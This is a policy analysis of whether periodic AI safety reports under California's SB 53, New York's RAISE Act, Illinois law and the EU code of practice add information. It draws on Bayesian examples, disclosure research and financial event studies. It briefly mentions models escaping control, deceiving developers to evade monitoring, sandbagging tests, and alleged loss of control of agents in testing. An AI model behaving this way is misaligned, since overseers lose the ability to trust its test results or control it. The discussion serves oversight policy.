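# Whether mandated periodic AI safety disclosures add information beyond what is already known

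## What AI developers must report and what counts as new information

A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. Governments worry that such a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or could carry out a cyberattack on its own. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have therefore written rules requiring these companies to report on the safety of their models. Companies publish some of the reports on their websites and send others confidentially to a government office. A report may be due when a company releases a model, every few months whether or not anything has happened, or within hours of an accident.

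How much the required reports add to what is already known depends on who must report what to whom, and on what counts as "new". Some of the information may not be new. The companies' own staff ran the tests described in the reports, outside researchers can test released models themselves, and several developers published safety documents before any law required them to. California's legislators acknowledged in their statute's opening findings that publishing a safety framework was already industry practice, but said that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient.

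### The reporting duties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, has applied since January 2026. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws, reproduces the full text. A "frontier developer" is a company that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, including later rounds of training. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer whose revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, was above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the reporting requirements apply only to large frontier developers.

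New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois's SB 315 use the same two thresholds. The European Union's computing threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth as high, according to Mondaq's legal commentary *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*.

| Document | Who files it | When | Who reads it | What the filer may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
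| Frontier AI framework (California; New York from January 2027; Illinois from January 2028) | Large frontier developers | Review at least yearly; material changes go online within 30 days | Anyone | In California and New York: trade secrets and matters of cybersecurity, public safety or national security, with a reason |
| Transparency report (same states and dates) | Frontier developers; large ones add risk summaries | At or before the release of a new or substantially modified model | Anyone | As for the framework |
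| Summary of internal-use risk assessments (California) | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Office of Emergency Services | Everything, as far as the public is concerned: exempt from records requests |
| Summary of internal-use risk assessments (New York, from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Every three months, or on another schedule that the state office agrees to | An office in the Department of Financial Services | As in California |
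| Critical safety incident report (California) | Frontier developers | Within 15 days; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from records requests; anonymized yearly totals from 2027 |
| Critical safety incident report (New York, from January 2027) | Frontier developers | Within 72 hours; within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The same New York office; for the 24-hour notice, a suitable authority | Exempt from records requests; anonymized yearly totals from 2028 |
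| Independent audit (Illinois, from January 2028) | Large frontier developers, through an outside auditor | Yearly | Full report: a state agency and the attorney general. Summary: anyone | Redactions in the public summary |
| Safety and Security Model Report (EU code of practice) | Companies that signed the code | Before a model goes on the market | The EU's AI Office | The full report is a filing with the regulator |
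| Risk report (self-imposed, for example by Anthropic) | The developer | On the schedule in its own policy | Anyone, apart from redactions | Whatever its own policy allows |

In its transparency report, every frontier developer must give its web address, a way to get in touch, and the model's release date, supported languages and output types, intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. Few people will learn much from this list. Large developers must also provide more substantive information by summarizing their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps they took under their framework. SB 53 sets no minimum length or level of detail for these summaries. A developer that already publishes a system card, the document of test results and safeguards that usually accompanies a new model, complies by including the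 required items in it.

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user. Lesser harm falls outside these summaries, even if a model causes a great deal of it.

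A company's duty to publish also depends on whether it releases the model. SB 53 defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that only the company's own staff use requires no transparency report, however capable it is. For such models, the law relies on the summary that companies send to the Office of Emergency Services, California's disaster agency. This summary, which is not made public, is the only routine filing the statute requires every few months.

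The quarterly requirement is also looser than "every three months" suggests. A developer may choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing, and the office has no explicit power to refuse. The developer sends a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, so how often and how thoroughly it assesses that risk depends largely on its own framework. The statute requires the office to review the incident reports it receives from developers but not the quarterly summaries, and a summary that no official reads gives the office no new information.

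The office must limit access to the internal-use summaries to staff with a specific need to know. Both the summaries and incident reports are exempt from the California Public Records Act, which lets residents request government documents. The legislature reasoned that publication might threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. From January 2027 the office must produce a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated information about incidents, but it has no such duty for the internal-use summaries.

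A different rule applies to published documents. A developer that redacts part of a framework or transparency report must describe the character of the redaction and justify it, as far as the reason for secrecy permits. It must also keep the unredacted text for five years. Readers may therefore at least learn that information is missing and what kind it is.

Few accidents qualify for an incident report. *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (CalMatters, 2026) describes the duty as covering only deaths, injuries and catastrophes that have actually occurred. But the statute also covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

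New York's law closely follows California's text but is stricter in places. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amended bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, requires a framework to describe "in detail" how a developer handles each topic, while California requires only that it describe how the developer "approaches" each one. In New York, a developer needs the state office's agreement to report on internal use less often than quarterly.

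The New York office can also do more with the information it receives. It may pass the internal-use summaries to other government bodies, while California's forwarding provision covers incident reports and reports from employees. Its annual report, starting in 2028, may include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, within limits for trade secrets and security. It can also require additional reports by regulation. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), large developers must register through a new state portal by January 1, 2027, and a new research center at Binghamton University will help the office review their frameworks. California's statute does not provide for expert review of this kind.

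Illinois's main addition is the yearly audit. National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* says the requirements for audits, frameworks, transparency reports and 72-hour incident reports take effect on January 1, 2028. A ban on material misrepresentations and a required yearly statement about ownership and contacts take effect a year earlier. California has so far set rules for AI auditors but has not required developers to hire one. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom asked a group of experts to consider mandatory verification of developers' filings with the state, according to TheWrap's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Signs Executive Order to Rein in AI*.

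The EU's AI Act places legally binding duties on companies that offer general-purpose AI models. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other means, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The code's safety chapter, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies only to models with "systemic risk", in practice the most capable ones.

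Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report before they put a model on the market. The report sets out how they identified, analyzed and reduced the risks, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. Signatories must also report serious incidents, within two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and within five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI signed the code. X signed only the safety chapter and Meta did not sign, Soares noted in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026).

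European officials can ask for more than the Model Report contains. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. One set of requests concerned security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models after release, but the Commission has not named the companies that received it.

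### Voluntary promises that the law can enforce

Anthropic's risk reports come from the company's own commitment rather than from any of these statutes, so they at least start as voluntary disclosures. Anthropic has committed to assessing, on a schedule, the combined risk from its models, including models that only its staff use, and to publishing the result. The SB 53 requirement closest in subject matter is the internal-use summary, which stays confidential.

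SB 53 can turn such a promise into a legal duty. A large developer must write, publish and comply with a frontier AI framework, which must cover ten topics, including how the developer assesses and manages catastrophic risk from internal use. A separate section sets a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework". If a company's framework says it will publish a risk report every six months and the company skips one, it has broken the law and the attorney general can sue, even though the state never required that report.

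Missing a deadline set in a blog post or a separate company policy does not trigger this penalty unless the framework incorporates that commitment. The company must still avoid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about its compliance with the framework, though statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. New York has the same mechanism, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

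This provision is weaker than it may sound, because the state can use it to make a developer deliver the report it described but not to require a better one. A developer can also drop the promise by amending its framework, provided that it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. California's maximum penalty for a single violation is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a large company, while the European maximum is 3% of revenue, or $300 million for a company with revenue of $10 billion. Only the attorney general can bring the case. Penalizing companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to keep those promises vague.

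Some documents are already hard to classify as either legally required or voluntary. OpenAI released its Frontier Governance Framework, which it designed to match the three state laws, on the day the Illinois House passed SB 315. Mondaq describes the framework as voluntary, which is true in that no state dictated the text. But California requires large developers to have some framework, so it would be wrong to count the whole document as something OpenAI would have published anyway. Other promises have no legal force, such as the agreement on responsible development that major AI companies signed with the White House in 2026.

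Prosecutors can also challenge a company's safety statements under general law, including statements that no reporting law required. When California sued OpenAI in November 2026, it relied on the state's ban on unfair or fraudulent business practices and on public nuisance law, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

### New to whom

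The same lawsuit shows that whether information is new depends on who receives it. The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. The state says this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). OpenAI has replied that the suit singles it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified. If the state's account is right, the employees who logged the episodes already knew the figure, the attorney general's office learned it from the company, and everyone else learned it on the day of the complaint.

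The information content of a disclosure is how much it changes what a specific audience believes. The audience's belief before the disclosure is its prior, which one can state as a probability. Five audiences matter for safety reports, and their priors differ considerably.

Insiders are the developer's own staff, managers and directors. They usually know the main results before anyone drafts a report, but a salesperson may learn about a dangerous test result from the system card, as the public does. SB 53 requires large developers to run an anonymous channel for safety concerns and to share what comes through it with officers and directors at least once a quarter.

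Outside researchers and forecasters can test a model once it is public, but they know little about unreleased models and how the company uses them. A page about internal use is therefore likely to change their views more than a page of scores for a product they can test themselves.

Investors care about revenue, delays and legal exposure, and large shareholders may talk to management privately. Lawmakers did not write these statutes for investors, and SB 53 provides that a fall in a company's share value does not count as damage to property. A safety report could still be news to investors if it makes a delayed release or a lawsuit more likely.

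Regulators receive the confidential filings and can sometimes demand more, so a public report may contain little that is new to them. The public sees only what companies publish and officials release, mostly through journalists, and seldom has a settled view on whether a given model can help with a biological weapon. A technical result can be new to general readers and still not change their beliefs, because they do not know how to interpret it.

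### A worked example

Suppose a developer reports that AI has made its own research at least twice as fast. None of the three state laws requires that figure. But CalMatters reported in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* that experts advising California recommended in November 2026 that developers disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development. Suppose the developer would make the statement with probability 0.9 if it were true and 0.2 if it were false, since companies sometimes exaggerate or measure badly.

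Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the reader's new belief:

new belief = (prior × 0.9) / (prior × 0.9 + (1 − prior) × 0.2)

An outsider who began at 30% ends at 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.14), or about 66%. An insider who began at 90% ends at 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.02), or about 98%. The same sentence moves the outsider 36 percentage points and the insider 8. It multiplies the odds by 4.5 (0.9 / 0.2) in both cases, but the insider's estimate could rise by at most 10 points.

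The calculation also has to cover the possibility that the report omits the claim. The chance of that is 0.1 if research has sped up twofold and 0.8 if it has not. The table shows how much a reader's estimate would change in each case. It also gives the average change the reader should expect before opening the report, weighting each case by how likely the reader thinks it is.

| Prior | Belief if the claim is there | Belief if it is missing | Expected movement |
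|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 66% | 5% | 29 points |
| 50% | 82% | 11% | 35 points |
| 90% | 98% | 53% | 13 points |

A report can still inform a confident reader. Someone who is 90% confident in a claim would become only slightly more confident if the report confirmed it, but would lose 37 percentage points of confidence if the report left it out. Before publication, undecided readers can expect to learn the most from a report. Looking only at reports that confirmed what experts thought would understate how much experts could have learned.

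The arithmetic is correct only if the statement is new evidence, not already reflected in the prior. Often it isn't, and counting the same evidence twice makes the report look more informative than it is. For example, an insider may be at 90% because she has read the internal survey that the report summarizes. The published statement repeats evidence she has already counted, so she should stay near 90%. Much the same is true of an outsider who saw the figure in an interview the month before.

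The result also depends heavily on the 0.2, the probability that the company would make the statement if it were false. A reader who thinks that AI companies boast about automation to impress investors might put it at 0.8, and would then raise their estimate only from 30% to 33%. If the company faced a real penalty for a false claim, the same reader might put it at 0.05 and raise their estimate to 89%. A legal duty could therefore add information even if the report's wording stayed the same, because readers would have more reason to believe it. It is doubtful that SB 53 does this for a claim about research speed. Its ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk, the management of that risk and compliance with the framework, and a company could argue that a productivity figure is none of these. "Twofold" would also need a definition, since doubling the code that engineers produce may not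 halve the time to the next model.

### Novelty, the mandate and usefulness

People who argue about these reports often conflate three questions: whether the content is new to a given audience, whether that audience would have learned it without the mandate, and whether the report does any good if the content is not new.

The worked example measures only novelty. A report can be novel even if the company would have published it without the law. Judging a mandate requires comparing what a reader believes after seeing the report with what the same reader would have believed without the mandate, when interviews, leaks, outside tests and voluntary publications would still have provided information. Suppose that without the mandate, the outsider's estimate would have risen from 30% to 55% by the end of the year. A report that existed only because of the law and left his estimate at 66% would then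 have added 11 percentage points by that date, not 36. It would also have informed him earlier, which may matter a good deal if he had a decision to make in the spring.

California's SB 53 filings differ in how much new information they contain and how much of it was disclosed because of the law. A transparency report from a company that had long published detailed system cards may contain much that is new about a model, but little that the company would not have published anyway. Few companies would voluntarily send a disaster agency a risk assessment every quarter, so the mandate probably accounts for most of what the agency learns from the internal-use summary. The public learns nothing directly from that summary. Whether SB 53 is informative therefore depends on the document and the reader.

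Legislators seem to have considered whether reports would be useful, which is separate from whether they contain new information. The California State Assembly's committee analysis describes SB 53 as a very light-touch law that focuses on transparency as the means of ensuring safety and accountability. Reports can support accountability even if every attentive reader had guessed their contents. They have confirmatory value when readers can use them to check earlier statements. They also put the company's position on record under a rule against misleading statements, so an attorney general who later learns of something different can compare the two.

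## Three views of what the reports are worth

People who study reporting laws disagree about what scheduled AI safety reports can achieve. Some think the reports will mostly repeat what informed readers already know. Others expect new information, because AI developers hold facts that outsiders cannot obtain. Researchers who study company accounts argue that a report can be valuable even if every reader could have predicted its contents, because companies speak more honestly when they know that someone will check.

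### Reports mostly repeat what people know

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) is the best-known general attack on reporting laws. It collects several hundred statutes from California, Michigan and Illinois that require one party to give another a standard set of facts, such as the terms of a loan. It then surveys the research on whether such rules help people make decisions, and concludes that they chronically fail.

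Some critics think mandated disclosure itself is at fault, because it works only if a long series of steps goes right. Lawmakers have to ask for the right facts. Companies have to collect those facts and explain them clearly. Readers have to notice the document, understand it and act on it.

Companies can comply without revealing anything awkward. When American health plans had to explain how they paid their doctors, almost none mentioned that the payments might make the doctors behave worse. More often, they described the payments favorably, for example as rewards for better care. An AI developer's lawyers could treat a safety report the same way. SB 53 lets the developer choose the wording, and the penalty for misleading statements gives lawyers a reason to prefer sentences too general to be wrong.

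Even honest companies struggle to make themselves understood. Under European guidelines, a drug's side effect is "common" if it occurs in 1% to 10% of the people who take the drug, but patients took the word to mean about 45% and doctors about 25%. Expert readers may therefore misread a safety report too, especially if it calls a risk "low" without giving a number.

In Ben-Shahar and Schneider's article, the closest parallel to a scheduled AI safety report is the yearly security report, with three years of crime statistics, that the Clery Act requires about 6,600 American colleges to publish. Colleges spend a lot on these reports, but the statistics are unreliable, partly because crimes are hard to define and count. AI developers would have similar trouble counting the times a model escaped their control.

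Readers also have limited attention. In *More Than You Wanted to Know*, a summary of his book with Schneider, Ben-Shahar (2014) described a mortgage form that a federal agency carefully redesigned. The form did well in laboratory tests, but real borrowers received it in a stack of at least 50 forms, easily more than 100 pages in all. Lawmakers who add a document rarely consider how much attention it takes from the others.

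Ben-Shahar and Schneider argued in *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) that reliable experts, where they exist, "do not even need disclosure mandates to do their work". They were responding to defenders of disclosure, who often say that ordinary people need not read the documents because experts can read them and pass on the advice.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider were writing about standard disclosures meant to help unsophisticated people choose, and did not claim that information never helps. Still, *Defending Disclosure*, a reply in the same publication, The Regulatory Review, objects that they overreached and ignored many cases in which mandatory disclosure seems to work. AI safety reports also go to specialists and officials, who are better equipped than a borrower with a stack of forms. The argument about experts is more serious for these readers, because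 a specialist can try a new model on the day of its release, follow its scores on public tests, and read what the company's employees write online.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz made a similar argument in November 2026, after METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. He wrote on thezvi that the results did not surprise him. Anthropic had estimated the speedup in a system card six weeks earlier, and people inside the laboratories had been warning loudly that little time was left. He asked why readers had not already taken those warnings as a sign of what the insiders knew.

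Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A skeptic can find the same tendency in the history of SB 53. According to the staff analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), an earlier version of the bill would have made public the risk assessments for models that developers use internally. Legislators replaced this with a confidential summary, so the public lost the part of the reporting it was least likely to learn elsewhere.

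Three business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, told the committee that filing every three months was unnecessary. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* supports much of the law but raises a similar concern. It notes that developers must file the summaries "even when nothing has changed" and argues that routine paperwork could obscure the signs of real risk unless the state analyzes and shares what it receives.

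Stanford Law School's *California's Disclosure Gambit* makes a more basic criticism, that SB 53 requires companies to describe what they are doing but not to prove that it works. Even if a developer described its safeguards fully and accurately, readers would not know whether those safeguards would stop a determined attacker.

### Developers know things that outsiders cannot find out

A specialist who follows releases and public tests learns little about the models that a company keeps for its own staff, and supporters of SB 53 based much of their case on this gap.

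After vetoing a stricter bill in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to recommend a policy. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley led the group. They concluded that the leading laboratories have "the most holistic information about their models' capabilities and risks", and compared AI with tobacco. Cigarette companies knew that smoking caused lung cancer and concealed it. Studying every new brand of cigarette would not have revealed what the companies' own research had found.

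The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection used this reasoning to defend the confidential filings. Its staff wrote that the most serious risks may appear well before a company releases a model. They also expected incident reports to narrow the gap between what the industry knows and what regulators know.

They also complained that the system cards companies had already published varied so widely in detail that a reader might wrongly conclude that one model was safer than another. SB 53's loose requirements may not solve this problem.

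Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025), two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment, presented SB 53 in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* as a model for "evidence-generating transparency measures" that would inform later decisions. They stressed that the law covers companies' internal use of their models, including the possibility that a model will get around the company's own oversight.

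If SB 53 works this way, it helps with what the committee's staff called the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report. A government that acts on little evidence may write useless or unnecessary rules, but if it waits for more, it may act too late to prevent harm. Required reports let it collect evidence in the meantime. Singer and Phillips-Robins thought the law might yield too little information about accidents because the legislature had raised the threshold for reporting them so high.

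*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders also need to look inside the companies. Most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, which rarely show the exact conditions of a company's test, whether the result would hold in other conditions, or whether the company softened or withheld bad results. For example, if a company reports that its model failed a hacking test, readers can conclude little without knowing how many attempts the model had and which tools it could use.

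Brundage and colleagues expect this problem to get worse, for four reasons:

- Companies may keep their most dangerous systems for internal use, or offer them only to selected customers, so testing the public products will reveal less.
- Criminals and governments already misuse AI, so companies may publish less about risks and safeguards to avoid helping them.
- AI systems will become more complex, with several models working together, and the final answer will reveal less about how the system produced it and how it might fail.
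- More capable models may deceive the people testing them or deliberately do badly on a test.

Brundage and colleagues share some of Ben-Shahar and Schneider's doubts about published documents. They write that transparency alone cannot give people good reason to trust AI companies, because many important details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. They want independent auditors to see the confidential material and publish conclusions that others can rely on. Several of the many coauthors work for organizations that evaluate AI models, including METR and Apollo Research, which might gain from a larger role for auditors.

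The METR investigation gives them an example. Its findings did not surprise Mowshowitz, but he noted that METR's own team had not expected a substantial speedup. He also quoted the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who pointed out that the acceleration is visible only when one includes Anthropic's unreleased models.

### A later check can matter even if it brings no news

Investors often have a good idea of what a company earned before its audited accounts appear, so the accounts may add little new information. In 1998, the accounting researchers Frank Gigler and Thomas Hemmer presented a mathematical model in which required reports serve to confirm what managers have said earlier. Ray Ball set out a similar idea in 2001. Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar (2010), in *Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure as Complements*, call it the confirmation hypothesis.

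The argument begins with facts that only managers know, such as how next year's orders are likely to turn out. If nobody compares a manager's forecast with the result, the manager has a reason to exaggerate. Investors realize this and discount the forecast, even if the manager is telling the truth.

Now suppose an independent auditor will verify the company's results at the end of the year. A manager who exaggerates in the spring can expect the audit to expose the exaggeration, and so has a reason to forecast honestly and precisely. Investors know this, so they believe the forecast and act on it at once. When the audited accounts are published, they confirm the forecast and the share price hardly moves.

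On this argument, audits and voluntary statements are complements, meaning that each is worth more when the other exists. The later journal version, *Audited financial reporting and voluntary disclosure as complements* (Ball, Jayaraman and Shivakumar, 2012), warns against judging audited accounts only by how markets react when companies announce their results, because part of the accounts' effect comes at other times, through what managers choose to say.

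An example with two dates shows how this could work for AI. In January, a developer releases a model and claims that its safeguards block at least 95% of requests for help with biological weapons. Half of all developers have strong safeguards that meet this claim, and the other half have weak ones that don't. Customers cannot tell which kind this developer has.

The claim brings in extra sales in proportion to customers' confidence in it, from $25 million if they are 50% confident to $50 million if they are certain it is true. A developer that makes no claim gains nothing, because customers assume its safeguards are weak. In June, an auditor tests the safeguards of every developer that made the claim. Strong safeguards always pass. A developer caught in a false claim loses $100 million in contracts and lawsuits.

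Without the audit, developers with weak safeguards lose nothing by making the claim, so all developers make it and customers' estimate stays at 50%. A developer earns only $25 million from a true claim because customers cannot tell it from a false one.

If the auditor catches 80% of false claims, a false claim costs an average of $80 million (0.8 × $100 million), which is more than it could earn. Developers with weak safeguards therefore don't make the claim, so customers can fully believe any developer that makes it in January. The June audit confirms the claim but adds no information.

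A less reliable auditor, who catches 40% of false claims, deters only some of them. A false claim then costs $40 million on average, which a developer can recover in sales if customers are at least 80% confident in the claim (0.8 × 50 = 40). More developers with weak safeguards will bluff until confidence falls to 80%. This happens when a quarter of these developers make the claim, because 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25) = 0.8. A clean audit in June then raises confidence to 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.6), or about 87%.

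| False claims that the auditor catches | Developers with weak safeguards that make the claim | Customers' confidence in the claim in January | Confidence after a clean audit in June |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | All | 50% | No audit |
| 40% | One in four | 80% | 87% |
| 80% | None | 100% | 100% |

The better auditor provides less news in June, but customers know more from January onward. Someone who judged the two auditors by how much their June reports changed people's minds would prefer the worse one.

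The result assumes, among other things, that the auditor can check the claim. Ball and colleagues caution that the effect is probably weaker for non-financial statements, because later results can't confirm most of them as directly as actual earnings confirm or refute an earnings forecast. An auditor can test whether safeguards block 95% of a defined set of requests, but a claim that the risk of catastrophe is "very low" is much harder to test, since a year without a catastrophe would prove little.

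The developer must also stand to lose more from a false claim than it would gain. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation would not by itself deter a false claim worth $50 million to the developer, even if the state caught every one. The rest of the deterrent would have to come from lost customers or lawsuits under other laws. And if the developer changes its safeguards in March, an audit in June may reveal little about whether its January statement was true.

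Ball and colleagues tested the hypothesis on company accounts and found support for it, as did Frankel, Kalay and colleagues in *Complementarity between Audited Financial Reporting and Voluntary Disclosure*. Brundage and colleagues describe the problem it would address in AI, which is that careful developers spend more on safety while careless ones can make similar claims at lower cost. The developers with weak safeguards do this in the example when there is no audit.

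A report can also turn private suspicions into shared knowledge. Suppose an insurer, a government buyer and a legislator each suspect that a developer's safeguards are weak. Each may be unwilling to act alone on a suspicion. A published audit gives all three the same evidence, and each knows the others have it. The buyer can cite the audit when canceling a contract, even if it only confirms what all three already suspected. Brundage and colleagues make a related point about favorable audits. Organizations that adopt an AI system could rely on a shared assessment and later use it to show they had taken reasonable care.

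SB 53's rule against false statements applies to what a company says in its report. The law also protects certain employees who report violations of its disclosure rules to the attorney general, so a false report could be exposed by the company's own safety staff as well as by outside auditors. But the legislature removed contractors from this protection, which the committee's staff says leaves outside testers and auditors without it.

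### Where the views conflict

Finding out whether the facts would emerge without a mandate could settle part of this disagreement. Ben-Shahar and Schneider expect good experts to manage without one, while the California committee doubted that outsiders could learn enough about internal use. Anthropic's letter supporting SB 53 gives some support to both sides. The company wrote that the law would formalize what it and many other developers already did, but warned that without the law, competition could push laboratories to cut back their safety and disclosure programs.

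A mandate adds less information if honest developers can arrange credible audits themselves. In the two-date example, an honest developer earns $50 million from its claim with the better auditor instead of $25 million, so it would pay up to $25 million for an audit that no law required. Developers with weak safeguards would not pay for one, so customers could infer weak safeguards from a missing audit.

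People also disagree about whether outside reviewers find more than companies would have reported on their own. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by British and American government institutes, which found problems that developers then fixed before release. A skeptic can answer that the company usually controls what reviewers see and what they may publish. Under the confirmation hypothesis, the number of discoveries is a poor measure of what a review is worth, because an auditor who finds nothing may have deterred the company from making false claims.

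They also disagree about fixed schedules. Reason Foundation fears that a quarterly filing can waste time if nothing has happened. A filing can also be out of date if much has changed, and Brundage and colleagues write that changes to an AI system can make an accurate audit misleading within days or weeks. They would keep periodic reviews for things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and add continuous automated monitoring and reviews after major releases and accidents. But a date set in advance helps with verification because the company cannot put off the check until its results look better.

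The hardest disagreement to resolve is about whether reports change what companies do. The Stanford Law School post describes the usual theory, in which customers, investors and the public punish companies for what they disclose. It expresses doubt that this is enough for a technology that could cause mass casualties, and notes that financial disclosure rules did not prevent the crash of 2008. Brundage and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that developers who expect an independent review may invest in stronger safeguards earlier. In the example, a developer with weak safeguards could spend the spring repairing them and pass the audit in June. Its published result would be the same as that of a developer whose safeguards had always been strong, so readers could not tell from the report that the audit had made the model safer.

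## How much news scheduled financial reports carry

Listed companies have published accounts on a fixed schedule for decades, and investors trade their shares every working day. A share price reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so a price movement around a report is evidence that the report changed those expectations. Nobody keeps a similar daily record of beliefs about the safety of AI models. Researchers have therefore measured the information content of financial reports much more thoroughly than that of safety reports, and their results are the best available guide to how much a scheduled report can add.

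### How an event study works

An event study compares a share's return around an announcement with the return that investors would have expected without it. The return is the percentage gain or loss from holding the share, including dividends. The difference is the abnormal return:

abnormal return = actual return − expected return

Researchers usually estimate the expected return from the share's past relationship with the whole market:

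expected return = a + b × market return

Here *a* is the share's typical return when the market is flat, and *b* is how strongly the share moves with the market. Suppose *a* is zero and *b* is 1.2. On the day the company publishes a report, the market rises 1% and the share falls 3%. The expected return was 1.2%, so the abnormal return is −4.2%. If the company was worth $100 billion, investors have cut its value by about $4.2 billion for reasons specific to the company.

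Share prices also move a good deal on days without any announcement. If this share's abnormal return has a standard deviation of 2 percentage points on ordinary days, it would move by at least 4.2 points in either direction on roughly one ordinary day in 28. If a report lowered the price by half a percent, its effect would be impossible to tell from ordinary noise.

Researchers solve this problem by averaging over many announcements. With 64 announcements, the typical error in the average falls from 2 percentage points to 0.25 (2 / √64), so researchers could barely detect a half-percent effect. Accounting researchers have tens of thousands of announcements. There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, and some are divisions of much larger companies, so an event study of AI safety reports could detect only large effects.

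The method also assumes that no other important news about the company arrived at the same time. If a share price rises on the day a system card is published, the cause may be the new model rather than the card.

### Investors anticipate most of the annual result

In the 1960s many accounting theorists argued that a company's reported income was meaningless, because it combined items that accountants had measured in different ways. *An Empirical Evaluation of Accounting Income Numbers* (Ball and Brown, 1968) tested this by checking whether investors behaved as if the figure meant something.

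Ball and Brown studied the annual results of 261 New York Stock Exchange companies from 1957 to 1965. For each company, they predicted the year's change in income from the changes at other companies. They classed a result as good news if it beat the prediction and bad news if it fell short. Then they calculated what would have happened to a dollar invested in each group 12 months before the announcement, after removing market-wide movements.

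By the end of the announcement month, a dollar invested in the companies with good news had grown to about $1.07, and a dollar invested in those with bad news had shrunk to about $0.91. Reported income was clearly related to what investors cared about, but most of the gap had opened before the companies announced their results.

In Ball and Brown's data, an investor who knew a year ahead which companies would have good news could have bought their shares and bet against the rest. This strategy would have earned an average abnormal return of 0.63% a month over the 11 months before the announcement month, and 0.92% in the announcement month itself. The announcement month therefore accounts for 0.92 / (11 × 0.63 + 0.92), or about 12%, of the total. Using several measures of income, they concluded that prices already reflected 85% to 90% of the information in annual income by the month of the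 report.

The annual report may have contained little news partly because other regular reports came first. Many companies published interim reports during the year, and Ball and Brown suggested that these were among the faster sources investors had used. So although the result seems to strongly support the view that scheduled reports mostly repeat what people know, it doesn't show that investors could have done without them.

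Investors also did not have to forecast the accounts for share prices to reflect the news in them early. If a company loses a big customer in May, its share price falls that month, and its annual report later shows lower income. The report adds little because investors could already see the loss that caused both declines. By contrast, an AI developer's staff may learn that an unreleased model has evaded monitoring, but outsiders usually cannot see that happen.

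*Ball and Brown (1968) After Five Decades* (Ball and Brown, 2019) repeated the 1968 study with daily American stock returns from 1971 to 2017 and found that the pattern had lasted. It compared companies whose annual earnings per share rose with companies whose earnings fell.

| Period | Gap in returns between companies with good and bad news |
|---|---|
| The 360 days before the announcement | 27.9 percentage points |
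| The day of the announcement | 1.2 points |
| The following 180 days | 2.2 points |

Only about 4% of the total gap opened on the announcement day. The gap on that day was positive in all 16 other economies examined and statistically significant in 14, but small everywhere compared with the gap that had opened beforehand.

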